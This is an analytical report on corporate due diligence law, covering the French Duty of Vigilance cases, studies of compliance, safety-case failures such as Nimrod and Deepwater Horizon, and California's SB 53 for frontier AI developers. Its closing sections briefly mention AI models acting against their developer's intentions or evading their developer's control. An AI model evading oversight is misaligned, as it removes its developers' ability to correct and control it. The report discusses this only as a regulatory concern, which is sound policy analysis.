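This reply justifies the question the judges asked, but they answered it too quickly, without examining the date of each dismissal. One of the six successful claimants lost his job on 23 March 2018, before the April emails and more than six weeks before the shareholders' meeting at which the company presented its 2017 plan. The other five lost theirs in 2019. By then the parent company certainly knew of the danger, but it had also audited the factory and replaced managers, and the dismissals had continued. Its intervention proves that it could act in Turkey, but not that acting would have prevented the dismissals, although it may have done too little. An award for loss of chance would have been easier to defend on these facts, but nobody had given the court a probability on which to base one.

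Using later repairs as evidence could also discourage companies from making them. Bright and colleagues warn companies of this risk but still advise them to repair the harm. This case supports that advice, because the settlement removed 72 claims that would have cost the parent company another €576,000 at €8,000 each.

### What the claimants received

| Claimants | Award to each | Total |
|---|---|---|
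| 72 employees who had settled | Nothing | €0 |
| 3 employees who did not prove their claim | Nothing | €0 |
| 6 employees | €8,000 | €48,000 |
| Petrol-İş | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Sherpa and ActionAid France | €1 | €2 |
| **Total** | | **€88,002** |

Each of the nine successful claimants also received €1,000 towards legal costs. The judgment awards €8,000 to each of the employees, although the court's press release, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), could be misread as awarding them that sum in total.

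The €8,000 consists of €5,000 for the violation of union rights and €3,000 for the lost job. Each employee had asked for €30,000 under those two headings. Including the claims that failed, each woman sought €70,000 and each man €45,000. The judges said they had considered wages and length of service, but they gave all six the same amount, even though some had worked there for about four years and others for almost nine. Clifford Chance also notes that the judges gave little explanation for their figures.

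These sums are small for a group with thousands of employees. The Constitutional Council struck out a maximum fine of €30 million, which is more than 300 times what Yves Rocher had to pay in damages. The court ruled almost exactly eight years after the first dismissals.

It is also unclear whether the ruling is final. The company said it was studying the judgment and would decide whether to appeal, according to a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn dated 25 March 2026. No appeal seems to have been reported since, and Bright and colleagues mention none in their analysis of 1 August. The judges made the awards payable immediately, so an appeal alone would not have delayed payment.

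## Have these laws changed what companies do, or only what they publish?

Due diligence laws have changed what companies publish and some of what they do internally, but no study has shown that the laws reduce harm. Most of the evidence comes from France, relies on what companies say about themselves, and dates from before any French court had ruled on a company's vigilance plan.

Researchers can assess these laws by counting the documents companies produce, looking for changes in practice, such as a company inspecting a factory it used to ignore, or measuring whether fewer people get hurt. The Modern Slavery Policy and Evidence Centre (PEC), a British research body, draws much the same distinction in *Updated: Effectiveness of mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence* (Modern Slavery PEC, 2024). It rates the evidence as relatively low in quality and finds very little on whether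 these laws prevent or remedy abuse.

### Most companies publish a plan, but many plans are thin

Nobody knows exactly how many companies comply, because there is no official list of those covered. The Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre, reports that campaign groups found 17% of the companies they counted had published no plan. SciPod's *How Human Rights Laws and Economic Competitiveness Can Co-Exist*, a summary of academic research, also relies on campaigners' data but says 93.7% had published one. On either figure, a large majority met the most basic requirement.

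One statistic suggests that the law quickly changed more than this. *Effectiveness of mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence* (Johnstone and Hesketh, 2022), the first version of the PEC's brief, says that 70% of companies started or revised their risk mapping in the financial year after the law's introduction. The figure comes from EDH's *Application de la loi sur le devoir de vigilance* (2019). EDH, an association of companies, read 83 plans published between September 2018 and June 2019, the second reporting year. It did not survey companies, and its sample left out most of those the law covers, including any that had published nothing.

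The brief also says that 65% of companies had a dedicated process for identifying human rights impacts, up from 30% before the law. The French original says that 65% of companies mentioned a dedicated human rights mapping, and that 30% of this group had started work on human rights before the law. The earlier share was therefore about 20% of the sample, so the increase was larger than the brief suggests.

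EDH's review also shows how much the early plans left out:

- About half the companies mentioned any indicator for monitoring their measures, and often it was one they already used.
- Just over a third mentioned discussing the plan with stakeholders, and only four companies had involved them in the risk mapping.
- Only ten companies said they had consulted staff representatives about the alert mechanism, although the law requires them to consult unions.
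- Only eight described their human rights risks in detail, for example by naming the recruitment of migrant workers rather than just "forced labour".

EDH helps companies with this work, so it had no obvious reason to make the plans look worse than they were. Its sample included plans from La Poste and Total, and the Paris court later found serious gaps in newer plans from both.

Three years later, Dubost and Potier still found that practice varied greatly. Companies generally assessed only their direct suppliers, and carried out their duty to reduce risks insufficiently and irregularly. When they involved stakeholders in the plan at all, they mostly just informed them. The Asser Institute's article also describes many plans as vague. It attributes this to the law's general wording and the lack of government guidance, but adds that companies seem wary of disclosing too much. If so, liability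 may be making some plans less informative.

### What company officers say they changed

Interviews give a better view of what happens inside companies. For *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law*, De Saint-Affrique interviewed company secretaries, compliance directors and chief executives at 20 companies, some of which the law doesn't cover. All the covered companies said they had mapped risks, built vigilance into their internal processes and trained their staff.

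Some of the changes affect what companies buy and from whom. The supermarket group Auchan refuses Brazilian beef fed on soy from the Cerrado, a savanna region where illegal deforestation occurs. Danone audited 184 sites in 2024–2025 and added human rights conditions to its contracts with strategic suppliers. One defence group requires each site director to sign a yearly list of the risks the site must address.

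The law also affects companies it does not directly cover. One of them, the agricultural group Avril, told de Saint-Affrique that the law had prompted it to map its risks. Other companies said that clients covered by the law had made new demands of them. Such demands can shift due diligence work onto firms with less money to do it. Johnstone and Hesketh cite a survey by the consultancy PwC and others, in which 80% of small and medium-sized firms said that large customers required them to take human rights measures without helping them do so.

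It is harder to tell which changes the law caused. Électro Dépôt, an appliance retailer that the law affects only indirectly, already visited suppliers in China and Turkey and closed store aisles while staff moved heavy goods. It did not design these precautions with the law in mind. De Saint-Affrique thinks new oversight structures at three indirectly affected companies owe more to growing pressure from EU rules than to the French law.

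Companies directly subject to the law mostly monitor themselves by counting audits, assessed suppliers and training courses. L'Oréal, for example, carries out about 1,200 social audits a year. The appeal judges in the La Poste case criticised indicators like these. Outsiders check the companies' work only occasionally.

Veolia, a water and waste company, told de Saint-Affrique that it considers how controllable a risk is, as well as its impact and frequency. This may be a practical way to allocate effort, but it could lead the company to rank a grave danger low because it can do little about it. In contrast, the La Poste judges made severity the decisive criterion. A frontier AI developer that ranked risks by how well it could control them might put the most worrying ones last.

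Workers' representatives also seem to have gained little influence. The railway company SNCF said it had involved unions in its alert platform. But a study of 14 covered companies by ITCILO (2025), the training arm of the International Labour Organization, cites academic research that found dialogue with workers is rarely a structured part of vigilance.

All of this is self-reported by managers who had reason to present their companies well. Still, the interviews, including the account of a ban on certain beef, are reasonable evidence that some companies changed their purchasing and not only their paperwork. They don't show how common these changes were or whether they protected anyone.

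### ESG ratings point both ways

Two studies of how the law affected companies' ESG ratings got opposite results. These ratings are scores that commercial agencies give companies for their environmental, social and governance performance. Both studies used difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in scores at covered companies with the change at other companies over the same period.

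Lafarre and Rombouts found in *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (2026) that human rights scores rose significantly after the law, especially at companies that started with low scores. They think this probably reflects better procedures, disclosure and internal risk management more than a reduction in harm.

*ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) studied 141 listed French companies from 2010 to 2023. In data from the ratings provider LSEG, the overall scores of covered companies fell by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 relative to companies below the law's size thresholds. The paper repeated the analysis with ratings from S&P Global. The table shows its estimates with a full set of controls.

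| Score | LSEG, change in points | S&P Global, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ESG | −13.8 | −3.5 |
| Social | −23.7 | −4.6 |
| Environmental | −16.8 | −3.5 (not significant) |
| Governance | +2.2 (not significant) | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Human rights | −37.8 | +5.1 (significant on one of two tests) |

A fall in scores need not mean that companies behaved worse. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that companies used to write policies and reports to suit the agencies' scoring methods, and that the law gave them a reason to concentrate on legal risks instead. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. They also suggest that the plans may have exposed existing problems. Either explanation fits the drop in social scores, since most vigilance lawsuits concern people's rights and safety. Either also fits the lack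 of a clear change in governance, which the law does not cover.

However, the method assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without the law, and the paper acknowledges that this was not the case. It adjusts for the different trends, but the result then depends on the adjustment. Companies also tend to score low when an agency first rates them and improve later, so newcomers catching up could make larger companies appear to decline. Results were similar for the 59 companies with ratings throughout the period, which makes this explanation less likely.

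More fundamentally, these agencies mainly score what companies publish. The LSEG human rights measure in the table is based on whether a company has an effective policy against child and forced labour and for freedom of association. A company could improve its score by adopting such a policy without changing anything in its factories, so a better score is weak evidence that it does less harm.

### The law did not noticeably reduce profits

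Business groups had warned that the French law would be expensive. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025), in *The French duty of vigilance law*, tested this using data on 11,504 French firms from 2008 to 2022. They compared how likely firms above and below the employee thresholds were to make any profit in a given year, and how this changed over time.

They found no significant effect once the law was in force. Staff costs, revenue and how quickly firms sold their stock did not change significantly either. The likelihood of making a profit fell slightly in the years before the law, possibly because firms were preparing for it. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues also found no significant effect on financial performance.

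This research measures the law's economic cost, not its effect on harm. The results could mean that preventing abuse is cheap or that companies did little to prevent it. The main measure is also coarse, because a company whose profit fell from €2 billion to €1 billion would count as unaffected. The results are good evidence against predictions of serious economic damage, but they don't show that the law worked.

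Reinsberg and Steinert also tested whether regulated firms lost interest in the UN Global Compact, a voluntary programme on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and found no significant effect. India, by contrast, asked companies to spend 2% of their profits on social causes, and Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues cite research showing that companies already spending more than this cut back towards the minimum. The French law sets no such figure, so companies have no obvious point at which to stop.

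### Germany relied on a regulator

In 2016, the German government promised to legislate if fewer than half of companies with over 500 employees were carrying out human rights due diligence by 2020. According to Johnstone and Hesketh, the government's 2020 survey found that only 13–17% were. Parliament passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in 2021. It applied to companies with more than 3,000 employees in 2023 and more than 1,000 from 2024, according to a text from the French Sénat.

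The German act differs from the French law mainly in who enforces it. A federal agency, BAFA, can inspect companies, order them to act and fine the largest up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. The act expressly excludes civil liability for breaches of its duties, although victims can still sue under other laws. In 2023, the first year of enforcement, BAFA carried out several hundred checks and imposed no fines. The lack of fines is hard to interpret because companies may have corrected problems during the checks, or inspectors may have looked only at paperwork.

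Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced plans to repeal the act, as the University of Zurich's *Economic Success and Ethical Supply Chains Not Mutually Exclusive* notes. In September 2025 his cabinet approved a bill to limit fines to serious breaches and abolish companies' duty to report. BAFA stopped examining company reports that autumn, before parliament had passed the bill.

This shows a weakness of relying only on a regulator. A government can reduce enforcement by changing the agency's instructions, but it can't tell victims or campaign groups to stop suing. Parliament could take away their right to sue, but it would have to do so openly. However, a regulator can inspect a company without waiting for someone to find the money and evidence for a lawsuit. No study has yet measured whether the German act reduced abuse. The Modern Slavery PEC concludes from the limited evidence, mainly from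 France and Germany, that due diligence laws have improved some corporate practices, but not enough to protect workers.

### Disclosure laws can be weak, or have the wrong effect

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires much less. Companies with a turnover above £36 million must publish an annual statement on modern slavery in their operations and supply chains, as Quantic's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2025) explains. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. Even so, an independent review for the UK government by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss estimated that around 40% of eligible companies were not complying in 2019.

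*Beyond Compliance* (2025), by the anti-slavery campaign group Walk Free, compares disclosures under the French, German and Norwegian due diligence laws with statements under modern slavery acts. It concludes that due diligence laws go further, provided governments design and enforce them well. Under the three due diligence laws, 74% of companies mentioned a process for remedying harm, but that figure comes from company disclosures and doesn't show whether victims received any remedy.

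The US conflict minerals rules are a rare case in which researchers have measured effects on people at the mining end of the supply chain. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies listed in the US must investigate and disclose whether certain minerals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. The aim was to deprive armed groups of income from mining.

Many buyers responded by avoiding minerals from the region. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea, 2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines with those elsewhere, before and after the act. It estimated that the act raised the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143%, and found suggestive evidence that mothers could afford less health care. The Congolese government also suspended mining in the east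 for about six months from September 2010, which makes the effect of the US law harder to isolate.

The companies that stopped buying did change their conduct, but children may have died as a result. Under international due diligence standards, companies should therefore use their influence over a supplier first and leave only as a last resort. The La Poste trial judges had a similar concern when they declined to order automatic contract terminations. A study that counts every abandoned supplier as a success could mistake harm caused by the law for a benefit.

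### How to recognise cosmetic compliance

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec set out the theory of cosmetic compliance in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She observed that many areas of US law reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Courts and regulators can easily check whether a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but it is much harder to tell whether these prevent wrongdoing. Companies therefore have an incentive to build the visible parts whether or not they work. She argued that such programmes may mostly be window dressing, so that the law deters too little misconduct while companies spend heavily on ineffective procedures.

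This criticism applies only partly to the French law. Having a plan does not make a company immune, as the La Poste case showed. But because the duty is an obligation of means, a well-written plan helps a company defend itself, so it still has an incentive to perfect the document.

A rise in the number of audits cannot show whether these laws have made companies more careful, because companies that only want to look careful will also order more audits. The same is true of longer plans, more training and better ESG scores.

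A decision against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a project because of a hazard found through its risk mapping, would be more useful evidence. Researchers would also need to check that similar companies exempt from the law had not made the same decision, and that the people at risk were safer afterward. If plans improved while budgets, purchasing and accident rates stayed the same, that would support the theory that the laws change only what companies publish.

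By this standard, the French evidence is mixed. Companies relabelled safety practices and chose their own indicators, which fits the theory, but Auchan's restrictions on beef count against it. Staff costs did not visibly rise, but this supports the theory only weakly, since large companies could do much useful work without it showing in their accounts.

A direct test would compare injuries or union dismissals at the suppliers of covered and uncovered companies, before and after 2017. Researchers would need to know who those suppliers were, but the judges refused to make La Poste publish its list. This kind of test may be impossible for the worst harms from frontier AI, because catastrophes are too rare to count. Researchers would have to look instead for decisions that go against a developer's commercial interests, such as postponing a release after a dangerous test result.

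### No study isolates civil liability

None of these studies can show whether the possibility of paying damages changes what companies do. The French law introduced the plan, the duty to publish it, injunctions and damages together, so a study that compares covered and uncovered companies measures the combined effect of all four.

Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of liability, by asking whether scores changed most on the subjects where the law had increased companies' legal exposure. Their results broadly fit that pattern. But companies also had to write plans on those subjects and could face injunctions over them, so the pattern does not show that fear of damages caused the changes.

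The data in both studies also end well before the Yves Rocher ruling, in 2022 for Reinsberg and Steinert and in 2023 for Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues. Both studies therefore describe how companies behaved when liability was only a threat and nobody knew how much it would cost. The ruling might make companies take that threat more seriously, or the small award might reassure them that losing a case costs little.

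Comparing France with Germany would not settle the question either, because their laws differ in regulators and fines as well as civil liability. The EU directive may offer a better test, since member states can choose their own liability rules. If some let victims sue for breaches and others do not, researchers could compare companies with much the same duty but different liability for breaching it.

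## What happened when hazardous industries had to write their own safety plans?

Food processors, chemical plants and armed forces have had to write their own safety plans since the 1990s or early 2000s. Their experience is more relevant to frontier AI than the French evidence, because explosions and air crashes are sudden, technical and rare. Pollution and food poisoning fell after planning rules came in, and the best study attributes part of the fall in pollution to the rules. There is much less evidence that such rules prevent rare disasters. Reviewers had approved plans with glaring faults before the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

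### Rules about planning

Most safety rules either prescribe equipment, such as a type of valve, or limit an outcome, such as how much of a chemical a factory may release. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines rules that apply earlier, while a firm is still planning. Under *management-based regulation*, the firm must analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and the government sets only general criteria for the plan. The Duty of Vigilance Law fits this description, but it relies on courts, while the American rules rely mainly on inspectors.

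The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has required meat and poultry plants to write their own safety plans since the late 1990s. Its inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Under the newer system, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), each plant lists what could contaminate the food at every stage and identifies the points where it can control the danger. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how to check the limit and what to do when something goes wrong.

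Chemical plants have similar duties. American regulators looked for new ways to prevent disasters after a 1984 accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1992 the workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted a rule for firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. These firms must analyse what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by factors such as how many workers could be hurt, write operating procedures, and audit their compliance every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a similar rule in 1996 to protect the wider public.

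Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best when firms differ so much, or their technology changes so quickly, that no single technical standard would suit them all, and when the government cannot easily measure the harm it wants to reduce. A chemical plant that has never exploded may just have been lucky, so an inspector can't judge its safety by its record. Frontier AI meets both conditions, and Coglianese has since recommended management-based regulation for AI, largely because AI systems are so varied and change so fast.

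However, these conditions only show that the alternatives are worse. The government still has to find out whether a firm has planned seriously and acted on its plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that this may be especially hard in the industries that suit the approach, since a regulator who can't tell which technology is safe may not be able to recognize good management either.

### Why a firm might prefer not to look

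Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model of a firm's incentive to study its own processes. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of showing the firm how to save $1 million. It is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The firm would then lose an average of $100,000, plus the cost of the study, so it would choose not to do it.

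A law that punishes firms only for ignoring the dangers they have found can discourage them from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm plans voluntarily only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost of planning, and it acts on the plan voluntarily only if acting actually benefits the firm. If a firm wouldn't plan voluntarily but would benefit from acting on a plan, the government only has to make it plan. If neither planning nor acting is in the firm's interest, the government has to enforce both, with penalties large and likely enough to outweigh what the firm saves by doing neither. Coglianese and Lazer think this last case is probably the most common.

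The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. The firms don't have to carry out their plans, and the public can't see them. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many firms only needed a push to look for savings, because using less of a chemical often saves money.

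Some precautions pay for themselves in AI too, because customers dislike unreliable products. But postponing a release costs a developer revenue and may let a competitor get ahead. The French law requires companies to implement their plans as well as write them. If a law required only a plan, developers would probably take the cheap precautions and skip the expensive ones.

### Pollution and food poisoning fell

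The best quantitative evidence comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. Fourteen states adopted planning requirements in the 1990s. Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) uses the differences between states to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants covered by the laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, which suggests that they changed their operations as well as writing plans.

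The comparison with other states matters because pollution was falling there too. Massachusetts partly credited its act for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average.

A weakness of Bennear's data is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state programmes, concludes that monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the figures. A fall in reported pollution may therefore overstate the real improvement if nobody checks the figures.

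The evidence on food is encouraging but less rigorous. After HACCP began, the USDA found *Salmonella* about 10% to 60% less often in its samples, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven types of bacteria tracked by health officials fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are national before-and-after comparisons with no unregulated group, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

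For chemical accidents, Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that safety practices improved, and support for the rules from both industry and unions. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But OSHA adopted its rule halfway through that period and the EPA only near the end, so the figure is poor evidence that the rules caused the fall. Ten years of claims are also poor evidence about the risk of a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, which might happen once in several decades.

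Coglianese and Nash, who are sympathetic to the approach, find in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that it can reduce pollution, but they doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough to make it the main way of protecting the environment. The American programmes relied on government oversight, not on lawsuits by victims, so their results cannot show what civil liability would add.

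### Inspectors often could not judge the plans

In 2000 and 2001, the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant breaches of the HACCP rules in 44 of them. In 42 cases, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 plants were less than 1% of those the department inspected, so the rate may have been different elsewhere. The breaches occurred even though the department kept inspectors at every plant it supervised.

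The inspectors could see whether a plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the microbiology expertise to tell whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas, and in the meantime firms were using plans that nobody had evaluated.

Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited fish processors about once a year and usually examined only one product line. In about half of the visits, that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the safety-plan rules took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply.

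Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, especially if it would be expensive to fix. The government relies on the firm's plan because the firm knows about hazards that inspectors don't, but this also lets the firm hide those hazards. This is a serious objection to any law that asks AI developers to identify their own worst risks.

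Some safety plans contained mistakes that took little expertise to spot. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, describes a British butcher whose HACCP food safety plan included false claims about hygiene awards and physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. The plan also left out the processing of bought-in products, and errors in handling those products caused a food poisoning outbreak. Environmental health officers had inspected the business and missed these faults.

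### The Nimrod safety case

Some industries require a more demanding document called a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It has to explain why the precautions are sufficient, not just list them.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

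The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The company had listed the fire hazard from the hot duct but had not properly assessed it, and left it both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

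Two groups of reviewers should have noticed. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without reading any of the reports. Those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had been flying for 30 years. A hot-air duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 did not change their minds.

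Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This supports the idea behind management-based regulation, since the exercise offered a real chance to find the fault. But it also shows that listing hazards is not enough. Unlike La Poste, which had left illegal work off its risk mapping, BAE Systems had listed the fatal hazard but failed to follow it up.

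In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave described a wider culture of "paper safety" in the British military. Safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The ministry routinely paid outside consultants to write them, and some of those consultants might never have seen the aircraft. The Nimrod's engineers and crews had taken no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed. Auditors checked how a safety case had been produced but rarely whether its argument was right.

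He also criticised safety cases that set out to prove an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. An AI developer preparing to release a model would face the same temptation. If its staff write the safety plan after the company has set a launch date, they have a strong incentive to reach the conclusion that permits the launch.

These problems also occurred outside the military. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

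Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them shorter, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. He also wanted the military or its regulator to write them instead of the manufacturers. This last recommendation partly conflicts with a due diligence law for AI, under which the developer would write its own plan. An AI developer usually both builds and runs its models, so it has the operator's knowledge as well as the manufacturer's interest in concluding that they are safe.

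### BP's oil spill response plan

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP, which was drilling the well, had a plan for responding to spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and the federal offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had approved it.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that much of the plan's wildlife appendix came from government websites, and that nobody seemed to have checked whether the material applied to the Gulf. The plan therefore discussed sea lions, sea otters and walruses, none of which live there. It also used identical words to describe the shoreline effects of three worst-case spills of very different sizes.

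Regulators did not need advanced engineering knowledge to see that the plan's mention of walruses was a mistake. The commission found that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to oversee deepwater drilling properly. The agency also collected the government's revenue from offshore oil, which gave it a reason to keep drilling going. Unlike the Nimrod safety case, this plan dealt with cleanup after an accident. A better version might have reduced the damage to the coast, but it would probably not have saved the eleven workers who died.

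### What frontier AI has and lacks

Planning rules seem to have worked best where people already understood the hazard and could measure the harm. Microbiologists know how *Salmonella* spreads and what temperature kills it. Regulators could sample meat, so they did not have to rely only on a meat plant's own account. The USDA also set separate limits on some bacteria, which plants could not meet by improving their paperwork.

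The small number of frontier AI developers is an important advantage for regulators. OSHA's chemical rule covers more than 25,000 facilities and the EPA's more than 15,000, too many for the agencies to study every plan closely. A small team of specialists could read every frontier developer's plan in full and question the people who wrote it. Regulators could also approve plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors. But the USDA's experience suggests that putting officials inside a company achieves little if they lack the expertise to evaluate its hazard analysis.

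Outside evaluators could supply some of that expertise. But Coglianese and Lazer note that auditors paid by the firms they inspect have an incentive to be lenient. QinetiQ, which had the title of independent adviser, failed in a more basic way by not reading the documents it was supposed to review.

The hazards of frontier AI are also less well understood. Some misuse resembles a conventional safety problem, because testers can check whether a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack and whether its safeguards stop it. It is much harder to know how a model might act against its developer's intentions, or which precautions would prevent this. AI safety teams have no record of catastrophes like the many plant explosions that chemical engineers can use for comparison.

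The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety. The Nimrod's reviewers took 30 years of flying as proof that the aircraft was safe, even though the design flaws had been there for most of that time. A developer may replace a frontier model after only a few months, so a clean record proves even less. Near misses, such as a safeguard that failed without causing serious harm, would be more informative, provided developers recorded and acted on them.

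A court could fix only some of these weaknesses. If a plan were public, a campaign group with no engineering knowledge could point out the error about walruses and ask a judge to order a correction. But the Nimrod's fatal hazard was buried in technical reports that even the official reviewers had not read properly. To find it, claimants would have needed access to those reports and help from someone who understood the aircraft.

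## Which due diligence duties already bind frontier AI developers?

The largest AI developers already have to plan for catastrophic risks, but no law on the French model makes them compensate victims when their planning fails. Their duties come mainly from laws written for AI, since general due diligence laws barely apply to them so far. California has required them to publish and follow a safety plan since January 2026, and the EU requires them to assess and reduce the most serious risks. Public authorities enforce these duties with fines, while victims seeking compensation have to rely on older law.

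### General due diligence laws barely reach AI developers

The Duty of Vigilance Law doesn't cover American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, however many people they employ. It could cover a French subsidiary with at least 5,000 employees, but the subsidiary's plan wouldn't have to address what its parent does in California. Mistral, the leading French developer, appears to employ far fewer than 5,000 people.

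The EU adopted its own due diligence directive, the CSDDD, in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. The amending law, Directive (EU) 2026/470, known as Omnibus I, entered into force on 18 March 2026. Clifford Chance (2026) and JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* describe the main changes:

| | 2024 directive | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
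| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | Common EU rule | Mainly national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

The 2024 text required each member state to set its maximum fine at 5% of turnover or more. The ceiling is now 3%, so a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion could pay at most €45 million. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply by July 2029, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

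Non-EU companies face no employee threshold. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly sell more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic probably do too, since a developer with €30 billion in worldwide sales would reach that level with only 5% of its sales in the EU. Mistral, as an EU company, would also need more than 5,000 employees to be covered. In 2029 the directive may therefore cover the American developers but not their main European competitor.

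Even then, the directive may miss much of the harm that AI models cause. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain covers suppliers, but on the customer side it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, not the people who use the product.

A claimant could use the reasoning of the TotalEnergies judgment to argue that the harm results from the developer's own decision to release the model. But that judgment interprets a French statute and does not decide whether a company must map harm that only some of its customers cause.

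### California makes developers follow their own plans

SB 53 is much closer to the French model in form. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act in full. It applies to "frontier developers", who use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the planning duties fall on "large" frontier developers, who together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A computing threshold suits AI better than the French headcount threshold, although it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is.

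The act is concerned with *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
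- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition is far narrower than "serious harm" in the French law. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as one catastrophe. The definition also excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere and lawful activity of the federal government.

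Each large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* on its website. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft, the response to safety incidents, and internal governance. Finally, it must address the danger that a model used only inside the company might get around its developer's oversight, a topic with no counterpart in French practice.

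The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from these documents, but it generally has to explain why and keep the full text for five years.

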